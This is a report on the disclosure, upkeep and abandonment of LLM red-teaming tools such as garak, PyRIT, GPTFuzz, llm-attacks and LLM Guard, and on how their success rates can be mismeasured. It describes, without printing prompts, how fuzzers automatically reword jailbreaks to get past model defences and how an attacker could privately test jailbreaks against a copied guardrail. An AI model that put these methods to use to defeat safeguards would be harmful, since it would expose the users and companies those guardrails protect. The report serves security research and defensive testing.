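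Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in response to a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hold back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews or news. Critics of the decision borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to expose and prevent misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that attackers could build one too.

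Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the comparison with software doesn't hold when the weakness is in society. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. That worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change this habit. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They also respond to the Brown students' argument by pointing out that many attackers can't rebuild a model, though some can.

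Tools that attack language models differ from GPT-2 because the weakness they exploit is in a product that its maker can change. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can retrain the model or add a guardrail, and every user gets the change at once. This is at least as convenient as a software update. If people have downloaded the model and run it themselves, the developer can only release a new version and hope they switch.

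Even a company with full control of its model may be unable to fix a jailbreak completely. A programmer can remove a faulty line of code, but a jailbreak exploits the model's general ability to follow instructions and play roles, which customers also pay for. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

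Developers can train a model to refuse particular jailbreaks, but variations may still work. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-Fuzzer* that Meta's Llama 2 resisted many public, human-written jailbreaks. Their tool then reworded those jailbreaks automatically and got past the model's defences.

Another difference is that SATAN could report a hole without breaking in, which let its authors publish the scanner while withholding their more intrusive tools. The usual way to find out whether a jailbreak works on a language model is to send it, so a developer who publishes the test also publishes the attack. In this respect, garak and PyRIT are closer to Metasploit than to SATAN.

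Open defences have a related weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that can both write fake news and detect it. When its developers filtered out the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Someone with a copy of a guardrail could similarly test jailbreaks against it in private and send only those that get past it.

The argument for publication is therefore weaker for language models than for software, but it still has some force. A company that can't fix a weakness in its chatbot can limit the damage, for example by removing the chatbot's access to customer records or its ability to send email. Publishing the tool helps the company learn about the weakness so it can make that choice. The argument is weakest for jailbreaks that extract dangerous information, because the user is the attacker, and restricting what the chatbot can access doesn't protect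 the eventual victims.

### How publishers limit misuse

Publishers have four common ways to limit misuse that fall between releasing everything and releasing nothing, and each has a drawback for defenders.

| Method | What it can prevent | What it costs defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Telling vendors first | Attacks before a fix is ready | Customers use a faulty product without knowing it |
| Withholding the strongest prompts | Copying of ready-made attacks | People without approval must recreate the attacks or test without them |
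| Selling early access | Free use of the newest attacks | Those who can't pay test with older attacks |
| Restrictive licence | Misuse by people who respect licences | Legal uncertainty, and sometimes a ban on commercial testing |

The studies of exploit code most strongly support telling vendors first. Volume 7 goes further and praises Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, for waiting an extra 30 days so that users can install a patch before the details are published. One of the Brown students says the whole delay in software is often about a month. Deadlines are harder to set for models. The vendor may be able to block a reported prompt within days but never remove the underlying weakness, so waiting for a full fix could mean never publishing.

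Before publishing, Yu and colleagues informed the companies whose commercial models they had tested. They released their tool's code openly but chose to share the jailbreak templates it had produced only with people who have a verified educational email address. The tool, which is on GitHub as GPTFuzz, is unrelated to the unmaintained LLMFuzzer. It takes a human-written jailbreak template, has a model reword it, adds a harmful question and sends the result to the target. If an evaluator judges the reply harmful, the tool keeps the new template for further rewording.

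Sharing the best templates only with people who request them from an educational email address stops others from copying them out of a public folder. It does much less to stop someone willing to run the code, because the starting templates came from public collections and the tool generates more. That person mainly needs money for the queries, along with some technical skill. A security engineer at a bank has no educational address and must pay for the same queries, while a malicious student could request the templates. An email address is a poor guide to intentions, but few research groups have time to check each applicant properly.

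Mozilla's free 0DIN scanner is built on garak and comes with 179 community probes, plus six taken exclusively from Mozilla's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for new attacks. The paid edition adds nearly 500 probes that Mozilla hasn't yet disclosed publicly. Mozilla says it will keep adding probes to the free version as it discloses more attacks.

The six exclusive probes in the free release amount to little more than 1% of the paid collection by number, though Mozilla describes the release as a meaningful portion of what its researchers have found. The delay gives model developers time to respond and pays for the bounties, but the organisations least able to afford testing get the newest attacks last. How well the delay keeps those attacks from criminals depends on who can become a customer, and Mozilla's announcement doesn't describe any checks on buyers.

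A restrictive licence, which might forbid harmful use or allow only research, relies on the law. It is unlikely to deter someone planning fraud, although the owner could use it to demand that a hosting site remove a copy. Companies do read licences, so the burden falls mostly on them. A research-only licence could exclude the consultants whom a small business hires to test its chatbot. A tool with such a licence also isn't open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't allow restrictions on what the software is used for. The 0DIN scanner's Apache 2.0 licence has no such restrictions.

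Withholding material works best when few people have it and others would struggle to recreate it. Either condition can fail, as when Mitnick stole withheld material and Brown students recreated GPT-2.

### Documented misuse

Reports of misuse often mix tools that attack language models, such as garak and PyRIT, with tools that use language models to attack ordinary computer systems. HexStrike AI, which the security researcher Muhammad Osama published in 2025, is of the second kind. It connects language models to existing security programs so that AI agents can look for weaknesses in a network and try to exploit them.

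The security company Check Point (2025) reported that people in underground forums began discussing, almost immediately after HexStrike AI's release, how to use it against the NetScaler flaws that Citrix had disclosed on 26 August. According to The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Weaponize HexStrike AI* (2025), some claimed to have succeeded, and some identified systems that appeared vulnerable and offered them to others.

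These are criminals' claims about their own work, which they have reasons to exaggerate. Secondary accounts differ in how far they present the claims as fact. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) describes criminals using the tool "in the hopes of" exploiting flaws faster. The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, goes beyond Check Point's account by presenting the harm as established and linking the tool directly to break-ins and installed backdoors. Attackers did exploit at least one of the flaws before Citrix had a patch, but this doesn't show that they used HexStrike AI.

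The case shows that criminals notice a new tool quickly, and that a developer's defensive intentions do little to prevent this. It isn't evidence that criminals use garak or PyRIT, which test language models and wouldn't help anyone break into a Citrix product.

Misuse of those tools would also be harder to document. A company that logs a jailbreak sees the prompt's text, which looks much the same whether the sender ran a scanner or copied it from a forum, so a lack of reported cases would prove little. But many attackers may not need a tool. People were sharing handwritten jailbreaks before Yu and colleagues collected them, and few users of the Crucible practice site automated their attacks. For someone who wants a single forbidden answer, pasting in a few known prompts is easier than setting up PyRIT.

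An attacker gains more from automation when there are many targets or a small success rate is enough, as when someone sends poisoned emails to thousands of AI assistants.

### What attackers gain when a tool is abandoned

After developers abandon a tool, people can still use the copies already released. SATAN is an extreme example. Day in Tech History's *April 5, 1995* says that newer scanners such as Nessus and SAINT replaced it, yet the archive of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, still offers SATAN 1.1.1, released in April 1995. The package includes *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*, the essay in which Farmer and Venema gave their reasons for writing the program. Deleting an abandoned project from GitHub would make it harder to find, but it wouldn't remove the forks and downloads that other people have made.

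Attackers' copies of the tools also go out of date. Their connectors break, and old jailbreaks tend to work less well against newer models. Skilled attackers and defenders can both repair the code in private.

Attack tools lose less of their value to attackers than to defenders when maintenance stops. A defender who wants a reliable success rate needs the connector, the attacks and the evaluator all to work. An attacker can do without the connector and evaluator by pasting a prompt into a chat window and judging the answer themselves. If only one prompt in an abandoned collection of 500 still works, a defender may be reassured by the 0.2% success rate, but that one prompt may be all an attacker needs.

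Attackers can also choose their targets. Suppose the attacks in an old tool still work against 2% of chatbots. A company that runs the tool on one of the other 98% will learn only that its chatbot resists some old attacks. An attacker who tries the same attacks on 1,000 chatbots can expect to find about 20 that are vulnerable.

Attackers of ordinary software often exploit old flaws. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. No language model in use is that old, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but the same conditions exist on a smaller scale. A company may run a model it downloaded two years ago because the chatbot works and nobody wants to retest it, or it may deploy a model with little safety training and no guardrail. An old jailbreak can be useful against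 such a company even if it fails against the newest models from leading laboratories.

A temporary restriction can also become permanent when maintainers abandon a project. If Yu and colleagues stopped answering requests, honest researchers would lose access to the withheld templates, while anyone could still run the code that generates new ones. If Mozilla closed 0DIN, the undisclosed probes might never reach the free version. People who had already bought or stolen the restricted material would still have it.

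## Why attack tools stop being maintained

Developers rarely explain why they abandon an attack tool. The histories of five projects suggest four reasons: a volunteer moves on, researchers finish a paper, a company switches to a newer tool, or one company buys another. Studies of ordinary open-source software give a rough idea of how often and why projects end.

### How common abandonment is

In *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017), Coelho and Valente started with the 5,000 most popular projects on GitHub in September 2016. After cleaning the list, they had 618 projects (12%) that had gone a year without a commit or whose owner had posted a notice that work had ended.

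Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects. They defined a project's core developers as the smallest group whose members are the main authors of at least half its files. In 315 projects (16%), all the core developers had left at some point. New core developers took over 128 of those projects, while the other 187, about 10% of the sample, had no replacements by the time of the study.

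*Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) gives a much higher figure for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. About 496,000 of its 801,000 packages (62%) had gone 12 months without a release. According to the paper, this overestimates abandonment because many npm packages are only a few lines long and may need no changes.

The length of the cutoff also matters. Avelino and colleagues found that 41% of core developers had at least one gap of more than six months between commits, while 18% had a gap of more than a year. A one-year cutoff therefore produces fewer false alarms, but defenders wait longer for a warning. It still produces some false alarms. When Coelho and Valente wrote to the developers of projects that seemed to have stopped, 17 of the 118 who replied said they were still maintaining theirs. One was building a new version and didn't want to put unfinished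 work in the main copy.

Coelho and Valente combined these replies with notices on project pages to find out why 104 projects failed. They left out projects whose developers considered them complete. Some projects failed for more than one reason.

| Reason for failure | Projects |
|---|---|
| A competitor took over | 27 |
| Nobody needed the project any more | 20 |
| The main developer lacked time | 18 |
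| The main developer lost interest | 18 |
| It relied on outdated technology | 14 |
| The code was too hard to maintain | 7 |
| Developers fell out | 3 |
| Legal problems | 2 |
| A company acquired it | 1 |

Only 29% of the developers contacted replied, and those who did may have preferred to blame a competitor rather than admit they had lost interest. The sample also predates LLM attack tools. Individuals owned 72% of the 618 projects, but companies own several of the best-known attack tools, so acquisitions probably matter more for these tools than the single case in the table suggests.

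### A volunteer stops

LLMFuzzer belongs to a personal GitHub account, and work on it lasted about nine months, from May 2023 to early 2024. Its page still has a promise of full documentation and a list of planned features, including more attacks, an HTML report and an autonomous attack mode. A notice that maintenance has ended appears above both, without a date or reason.

The obvious guess is that developers stop maintaining attack tools because they lack time or interest. Of the developers who responded to Coelho and Valente, 69% had received no funding for their project. One developer had started a project during a long holiday and, after returning to work, found that the project needed five or six hours a day.

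Projects that rely on one person are common and fragile. Avelino and colleagues found that 57% of the projects in their sample had a single core developer. Suppose each core developer has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. A project with one core developer then has a 20% chance of losing all its core developers that year, while a project with three has a less than 1% chance (0.2³), if the three would leave for unrelated reasons.

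Projects also tend to lose their core developers early. In Avelino and colleagues' sample, 59% of the losses came within two years of the project's start. This figure may understate the problem, because the researchers excluded projects that had less than two years of activity or carried a notice of abandonment, either of which would have ruled out LLMFuzzer.

Someone could still revive LLMFuzzer. In 86% of the projects that recovered, one new core developer was enough, and 64% of recoveries began within a year of the project losing its core developers. By the study's figures, about 204 projects still had no new core developer after two years, and only about 16 (8%) found one later. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the researchers couldn't follow the most recent cases for long. By early 2026, LLMFuzzer had gone more than two years without a core developer.

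The original developer may also come back. *Myth* (2024), a paper that disputes how much the loss of core developers matters, cites a study of 18 projects in which 45% of core developers stopped for at least a year. Those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. LLMFuzzer's developer is probably less likely to return, because someone who posts a public notice has presumably thought about the decision to stop.

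A notice that maintenance has ended helps people who depend on the software. Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, found that developers remove an abandoned package faster when its owner has explicitly declared it end-of-life. Without such a notice, many do nothing. According to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024), which summarises the same research, the abandonment of widely used npm packages directly exposed hundreds of thousands of projects, most of which never removed or replaced the package.

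LLMFuzzer's owner invited people to fork the code but did not invite them to take over the original repository. This makes a revival harder, because users who find the old page may not find the new one. In a survey by Avelino and colleagues, 19% of the new core developers who answered the question named lack of access to the main repository as a barrier.

But handing over a repository to a stranger is also risky. In 2018 the owner of event-stream, an npm package, unknowingly passed it to a malicious developer, who added code to steal cryptocurrency. An attack tool would be an attractive target for such a developer, because its users often give it the login details for their own chatbots.

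### A paper is finished

The llm-attacks repository dates from 27 July 2023 and accompanies a research paper. By April 2025 it had 3,836 stars and 519 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms. Its 63 open issues (unclosed questions, bug reports and requests) compare with a median of 18 for the failed projects in Coelho and Valente's sample. Popular projects attract more questions, so the count reflects the project's popularity as well as neglect.

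The original repository's last recorded change came on 2 August 2024. One day earlier, according to the project's list of updates, the researchers had released nanoGCG, a faster and simpler version of the same search method that users can install with one command. They put it in a separate repository under the company Gray Swan AI's account. Someone who checked only the original repository would wrongly conclude that its developers had dropped the method rather than moved it.

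The original code was written for an experiment. Its instructions specify one version of a supporting package, and it works only with models based on LLaMA or Pythia. Supporting newer models would have meant rewriting parts that the published results depended on, so starting again made sense for both users and the researchers.

Coelho and Valente heard from 17 developers who considered their projects finished. One had built his on Git and Unix utilities and expected it to work for many years without updates. llm-attacks is finished in a narrower sense, because it preserves what the researchers did in 2023. Its list of updates directs users to nanoGCG, but users can't learn from it whether anyone will answer the 63 issues.

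### A company moves to a newer tool

Microsoft built Counterfit for earlier kinds of AI systems, such as image classifiers and fraud detectors. Many of the attacks listed on Microsoft's project page make small changes to an image, a sentence or a row of data until the program gives the wrong label. A chatbot that reveals a secret or writes a threatening message hasn't mislabelled anything, so these attacks don't transfer easily to language models.

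Microsoft's red team began testing generative systems in 2022 with a set of one-off scripts, which grew into PyRIT. When Microsoft announced PyRIT in February 2024, it said that the underlying principles and the ways to attack a system had changed since Counterfit. Testers now had to look for offensive or inaccurate content as well as security failures.

The last recorded change to Counterfit was on 4 October 2023, between those first scripts and the announcement. The timing is consistent with the team having turned to other work, though Microsoft hasn't said so. In the announcement, Microsoft said Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning and didn't call PyRIT its successor. PyRIT only partly replaces Counterfit, because the two tools test different things.

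Microsoft doesn't appear to have archived Counterfit. Ecosyste.ms listed it as not archived in March 2025, with 24 open issues. In April 2026 the project page had no notice that the tool was archived or no longer maintained, and it didn't mention PyRIT. It still listed support for Windows and macOS as in progress. Someone who finds Counterfit on a list of AI security tools could easily spend a day installing it before realising that it wasn't made for chatbots.

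Microsoft's Counterfit shows that a company's backing gives a project only limited protection, though one developer who answered Avelino and colleagues saw no danger to a project because a company backed it. A large team makes a project safer when its members would leave for separate reasons. A company can reassign all of them at once, so the 0.2³ calculation doesn't apply to colleagues with the same manager.

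Competition was also the most common cause of failure in Coelho and Valente's study, and the competitor was often the company that ran the platform. Google had displaced seven of the projects and Apple five. Counterfit is unusual because the newer tool, PyRIT, came from Counterfit's own owner, which could have added a link to it in a few minutes.

### A company is bought

The security company Protect AI owned two guardrail projects, Rebuff and LLM Guard. Palo Alto Networks bought the company in 2025, and both projects are now archived. Judging by the order of the dates, the purchase was probably not the cause.

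Protect AI released Rebuff, a tool meant to detect prompt injection, under an open-source licence in October 2023, along with two other tools, according to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source* (2023). Rebuff's last release came in January 2024, and Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change to its code on 7 August 2024. Cankurt, in *Rebuff*, dates the project's archiving to 16 May 2025. That is consistent with Ecosyste.ms, which still listed it as not archived six days earlier.

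Rebuff had been inactive for months before 2025 began. Protect AI more likely dropped it because the company had two overlapping guardrails and chose one. Cankurt reports that the company moved its work on prompt injection into LLM Guard. Rebuff's end was more like Counterfit's than like that of a tool dropped because of a takeover.

LLM Guard is a better example of the fourth route. It offers 15 checks on inputs and 20 on outputs. Oleksandr Yaremchuk, one of its creators, told Help Net Security that he wanted it to become "the market's preferred open-source security toolkit". Developers were still changing the code on 13 May 2025, and the last release came that month. A March 2026 mirror of Protect AI's GitHub page lists LLM Guard as last updated in December 2025, with no archive label.

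Ben's post *LLM Guard Is Archived* reports that the repository was archived on 9 July 2026. The post appears on the website of Grepture, which sells a rival product, so Ben has an interest in persuading LLM Guard's users to leave. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* independently lists the repository as archived and adds that Protect AI no longer maintains the detection models that the software downloads. The archiving is therefore well supported, but the exact date comes from Ben alone.

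Ben says development slowed after the purchase because priorities shift when a company is bought. The order of events is consistent with this. Palo Alto Networks has also absorbed Protect AI into a commercial product line, Prisma AIRS, and a company has less reason to improve a free guardrail when it sells a paid one. But Protect AI might have stopped maintaining LLM Guard even without the purchase, as it had already done with Rebuff.

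About 14 months passed between LLM Guard's last release and its archiving. For most of that time, a user who checked only for an archive label would have seen no sign of a problem. Teams that had already switched from Protect AI's Rebuff to its LLM Guard now face a second move. At least one group has published a fork and promised to keep it updated.

How much an abandoned tool affects a team depends on how the team uses it. *Designing Abandabot*, based on interviews with 22 open-source maintainers, identifies four factors that determine how much an abandoned component affects a project: how deeply it is built in, whether alternatives exist, how important its function is, and outside pressures. A guardrail is deeply built in and important, so losing its maintenance matters more than losing that of a scanner someone runs before each launch, which is easier to replace.

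### Promptfoo after its sale

Promptfoo began much as LLMFuzzer did. Ian Webster wrote it on nights and weekends while leading LLM engineering at Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. He then found a co-founder, raised more than $23 million and built a staff of 23. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced it would buy the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses.

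The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep maintaining the open-source tool and to support a wide range of models and providers, but they didn't commit to a number of staff or a length of time. OpenAI pledged to keep the tool open source under its current licence, but a licence only governs what people may do with the code. LLM Guard stopped being maintained even though it kept its open-source licence.

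The developers have kept working so far. They published a release on 25 October 2026, more than seven months after the announcement, and were still changing the code in November. LLM Guard, by comparison, had its last release in the year its owner was sold. Regular releases are better evidence of continued maintenance than a pledge, though seven months is a short record.

Ownership raises a separate problem, which more releases would not solve. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which people use to test models from OpenAI and its rivals. The Next Web points out that developers across the industry, including teams at Anthropic and Google, adopted the tool on the understanding that it belonged to its community and not to any one vendor.

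OpenAI could favour itself by adding fewer attacks that work well on its own models, or more that work well on a competitor's. It could also do this unintentionally, because staff who know OpenAI's models best will probably check the connectors and evaluators against those models first, and may be slower to notice a scoring error that affects another company's models. A rival might also hesitate to use Promptfoo's paid service, because the results would list weaknesses in the rival's own products.

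Because the code is open, anyone can see when a developer removes an attack or changes a scoring rule, which limits how far a biased owner could skew the tool. But outsiders can't see an attack that OpenAI's staff discovered and decided not to add. The Next Web published its article when the deal was announced, so the concern is about incentives, not anything OpenAI has done with the tool since.

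Other attack tools have the same conflict, since Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta all develop models as well as attack tools. Promptfoo used to stand out because its owner had no model to protect. A buyer comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's now has more reason to check the results with a second tool.

### Why upkeep is harder for attack tools

Most software needs maintenance, but an attack tool depends on things that change unusually fast. It has to work with models that their providers regularly replace, and send them attacks that are still worth trying. The developer who expected his finished project to keep working for years had built it on interfaces that hardly ever change.

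*When the Model Retires* (2026) contrasts the retirement of a hosted model with ordinary deprecation, in which a library's developers mark a feature for removal and users are supposed to adapt. It notes that Java programmers largely ignore these warnings and that most never update the affected code. This often causes them no problems, because they can keep using an old copy of the library. Nobody outside the provider has a copy of a hosted model, so when the provider switches it off, every test that relied on it fails, including tests in which that model wrote the attacks or scored the replies.

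This work adds up even if the tool never improves. If a tool connects to ten providers, each provider makes two changes a year that break its connector, and each repair takes half a day, the developers spend ten working days a year just keeping the tool working. Microsoft can easily spare that time, but it would take up most of a volunteer's annual holiday.

Few people are able to help maintain these tools. A good maintainer has to understand security testing, language models and ordinary software engineering, and people with that mix of skills can find well-paid work. The evidence for a shortage is indirect. Ecosyste.ms counts only 12 authors for Rebuff, and going by its figures, one of them made just over half of the 314 commits. Promptfoo has had more than 248 contributors, so a tool can attract help, but it also had investors and a paid staff to review contributions.

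New maintainers often come from a project's users. In Avelino and colleagues' study, 53% of the people who took over projects said they did so because they were using the software themselves. Attack tools may gain fewer maintainers this way, because someone who scans a chatbot once before launch can switch to another scanner if the first one breaks, and may not know how to write a new attack.

Asking for help isn't enough to keep a project going. LLMFuzzer's page pointed to contributing guidelines, and the project lasted nine months. Coelho and Valente found guidelines for contributors in 72% of the most popular projects and only 16% of the failed ones. It is at least as likely that popular projects write guidelines because so many people want to contribute as that guidelines keep a project alive.

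Academic incentives favour new work over maintenance. A researcher who invents an attack can publish a paper that others will cite, while spending the same month answering the 63 issues on llm-attacks adds nothing to a job application. Maintenance can also stop because students graduate or grants run out. None of the researchers behind llm-attacks has given this as a reason, and they did write a better version of their code, so the argument explains a general tendency more than their decision.

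Benchmarks are a partial exception. AgentDojo also came from a university, and its developers were still changing it in June 2026. Researchers cite a benchmark each time they use it to test a new model or defence, so its creators benefit for as long as it runs. An attack's creators are cited whether or not the code works, since later papers can cite the idea.

Companies maintain the most active tools, but Microsoft, which maintains PyRIT, stopped maintaining Counterfit. PyRIT differs because Microsoft's red team uses it in its own work, so a fault delays the company's staff as well as outside users. For a defender choosing a tool, the owner's continued use of it is a better sign of maintenance than the owner's size.

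A tool is also more likely to stay maintained if other organisations depend on its code. LLMFuzzer had no such users, but Red Hat and Mozilla depend on garak. If NVIDIA stopped maintaining garak, each would have a commercial reason to keep it working and engineers who already know the code.

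## When an old tool still runs but reports the wrong result

When an unmaintained attack tool fails, the run may stop or print an error, and the defender loses some time. The tool can also fail silently, finishing the run but reporting a wrong success rate. A defender who trusts that rate might release a vulnerable chatbot or spend a week repairing one that has no fault. Both kinds of failure can occur at any stage, from installing the tool to scoring the last reply.

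### Installing the tool

An attack tool depends on packages that other people maintain. Its developers can pin a package so that users install exactly the version the developers tested. After a few years, that version may not run on a current copy of Python, or two packages may need different versions of a third. The installer then stops with an error, so the user can see that something is wrong. llm-attacks could fail this way because its instructions name one version of a supporting package.

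If the developers don't pin a package, the installer fetches the newest version. The tool may then crash because that version lacks a function it calls. It is worse if the function still exists but behaves differently. Suppose a newer version cuts the default length of a reply from 500 words to 20. In the "heron" test, the tool would still send all its requests but would find the code word in few of the cut-off replies, so the chatbot would seem to have improved even though nobody had changed it.

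### Reaching the target

When a provider changes its interface, an old connector sends requests in the wrong form or looks for the answer in the wrong place. If the connector stops at the first error, the user can see that it failed. But if it turns each error into an empty reply and continues, the evaluator scores those replies like any others, and the user may not notice the failure.

In the first section's example, the chatbot revealed "heron" in 30 of 200 replies, a rate of 15%. If the provider now rejects half the requests at random, the tool will find the word about 15 times and report a rate of about 7.5%. An evaluator that looks for refusal phrases would instead overstate the rate, because an empty reply contains no refusal. It would count the 100 rejected requests as successful attacks and report at least 50%.

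*Chat Templates*, a post in the Asimov's Addendum newsletter, says that most providers have settled on OpenAI's interface format, though the format keeps changing. One repair to a connector may therefore restore an old tool's access to several providers.

Replies from newer models can also include parts that older connectors weren't built to read. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often return that working in a separate field. A connector that reads only the answer field wouldn't pass the working to the evaluator, so a test for leaked secrets could miss a code word that appears there.

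When a provider withdraws a model, a tool that requests it usually gets an error. If the provider instead redirects the old name to a newer model, the tool runs without an error but reports results under the name of a model it didn't test. If the redirected model is the evaluator, success rates can shift even though the target and the attacks haven't changed. A defender who has kept the old replies can fix this by scoring old and new replies with the same evaluator.

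### Formatting the conversation

Anyone who runs an open model themselves has to format the conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Special control tokens mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, and a chat template is the rule for placing them. Providers of hosted models handle the formatting on their own servers, so formatting problems mainly affect research code and scans of open models.

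Chat templates differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different control tokens, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Adding the special tokens twice also hurts performance. If the tool leaves out the marker that opens the reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model accepts any sequence of tokens, so a tool can make any of these mistakes without causing an error.

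A formatting fault can raise or lower an attack's measured success rate. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that applying the chat template lowered the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and raised it on Qwen3-4B, so a defender can't correct an old result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The study's main comparison held with and without the template, as incomplete prompts succeeded more often than complete ones on both models. An old tool with this fault may still rank two attacks correctly even if it gets both rates wrong.

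A package update can turn this silent failure into a visible error. Since version 4.44, Hugging Face's transformers package, which many developers use to run open models, has not allowed a default chat template. *As of transformers v4.44, default chat template is no longer allowed* (John6666, 2025) is a reply to a user with this problem. The change inconveniences anyone reviving old code, but a default template may not match the model, so an older version of the package could have let the same run finish with bad input.

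### How far small faults move the result

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such details. They ran GCG, the search method from llm-attacks, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different setups, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen. The first row below is the starting point, and each later row changes one thing.

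| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit precision | 77% |
| Hugging Face's chat template | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG | 78% |
| Token filter that allows non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| Model compressed to 8-bit precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Leaving out the system message, the hidden instructions that come before the conversation, cut the attack success rate by 30 percentage points. A tool that dropped it by mistake would make this model look much safer than it is. The smaller gaps may be partly due to chance. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a 50% success rate on 150 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%, and many published tests use fewer prompts.

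*AdversariaLLM* (2025) introduces a toolbox that corrects three faults its developers found in existing code. Beyer is also the contact for this paper, so the two works aren't independent, and the developers have an interest in showing that other tools are faulty. But they describe each fault precisely enough for others to check.

The first fault is that a tool can report successes that no real attacker could reproduce. GCG searches for tokens directly, but a real user can only type text, which the model's software splits into tokens. Some token sequences can never result from typed text because neighbouring tokens would merge. Older filters checked only the attack string and missed merges where it meets the surrounding text. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate strings, a new filter that also catches these merges rejected about 2% more candidates than nanoGCG's filter, and the difference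 affected 94% of runs.

Other errors in handling tokens make attacks look weaker than they are. When the toolbox's developers corrected the handling of spaces and end-of-turn markers along with the filter, GCG's success rate on the same model and prompts rose by up to 28%. Beyer and colleagues had earlier found that mishandling one space token could lower the rate by 28%. Both results come from Llama 2 7B, so they may largely reflect the same error.

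The third fault appears when a tool sends several prompts of different lengths through an open model at once to save time. With the standard function, the first 256 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's replies matched those from one-at-a-time runs in only 19% of cases. The replacement raised this to 71%, but did slightly worse than the standard function on Phi-3-mini. A different reply isn't necessarily a more harmful one, so it is unclear how much this fault changes success rates.

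*AdversariaLLM* also found templates that insert the current date. The same stored test can then send a model different input each day, so this year's result may not be comparable with an old one.

Age didn't cause most of these faults. nanoGCG was less than two years old when the toolbox came out, and any of these faults in llm-attacks were there from the start. Maintenance matters because someone has to fix a fault once it is known. In an abandoned tool, the fault remains and users may never hear of it.

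### Testing the tool before the target

A defender can catch many silent failures by running the tool on chatbots whose correct result is known. For the "heron" test, one chatbot might be told to give the word to anyone who asks, and another might not have been given the word at all. The tool should report close to 100% for the first and 0% for the second. If it doesn't, the fault is in the tool or its settings.

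It also helps to read the first few inputs exactly as the model receives them, along with the full replies, and to count errors and empty replies separately from failed attacks. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking tokens instead of text, because some misplaced spaces are invisible once the tokens are converted back into text.

These checks would miss a fault that weakens only one kind of attack. The defender can look for such a fault by repeating an old published test on the same open model. If the tool's developers reported a 70% success rate in 2023 and the tool now reports 40% with the same model file, prompts and settings, the most likely cause is the surrounding software. The defender can't make this comparison with a hosted model that the provider has since replaced or withdrawn.

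### Running old code with live access keys

An attack tool usually needs a login or an access key (a secret string that identifies a paying account) to reach a chatbot. LLMFuzzer keeps login details in its settings file. Every package the tool installs normally runs with the same permissions as the tool, so a single malicious package could read the file and send those details elsewhere.

A harmless package can become malicious, as event-stream did when a new owner added code to steal cryptocurrency. A tool that always installs the newest versions would pick up such a change automatically. Pinning versions avoids this and makes an old experiment repeatable, but the pinned versions can be the least safe to install because their security holes are public.

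Attack tools pose a further risk because they handle text that their attacks elicit from a model. If a tool puts a reply into an HTML report without neutralising any code in it, the tester's browser may run that code when the report opens. Research tools may also download model files, and files in some older formats can run code when loaded.

A defender can limit the damage without auditing the whole tool. The safest arrangement is to run it in an isolated virtual machine that holds no other passwords, using a new API key that the defender cancels after the test. A $50 spending limit on the key caps what a thief could charge to the account, but it doesn't protect any data the key can reach. To protect that data, the defender needs to test a copy of the chatbot that has invented customer records and can't send real email.

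### What the 37% error figure means

Even when every earlier stage of a run works, the result still depends on the evaluator. In a 2024 comparison, Brokman and colleagues ran about 5,000 prompts from four scanners against four models, then labelled 1,045 replies by hand to check the scanners' verdicts. They report misclassification rates of up to 37%.

That figure is the worst case, from garak on one category of attack. The matching entry in Brokman and colleagues' results is for Cohere's Command R model and is one of 40 combinations of attack set and model. They call the figure an "error rate in detecting successful attacks", which suggests that the evaluator missed 37% of the attacks that worked. But they also describe it more loosely as misclassification, and they give no formula. For the same case they report a margin of error of 26%, without explaining how the two numbers relate.

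The largest of 40 estimates from small samples will also tend to be too high, and the labelled set included only 90 garak prompts from that category. Most of garak's other margins of error were between 10% and 19%. But the researchers left out replies whose outcome was unclear, so the evaluators might do worse on a full log.

Some of the margins are implausibly small. The margin for PyRIT's jailbreaks on Command R is 0.01%, but one mistake in the 120 labelled PyRIT jailbreak replies would be an error of 0.8%. These entries may be misprints, which weakens the finding that PyRIT had the most reliable evaluator.

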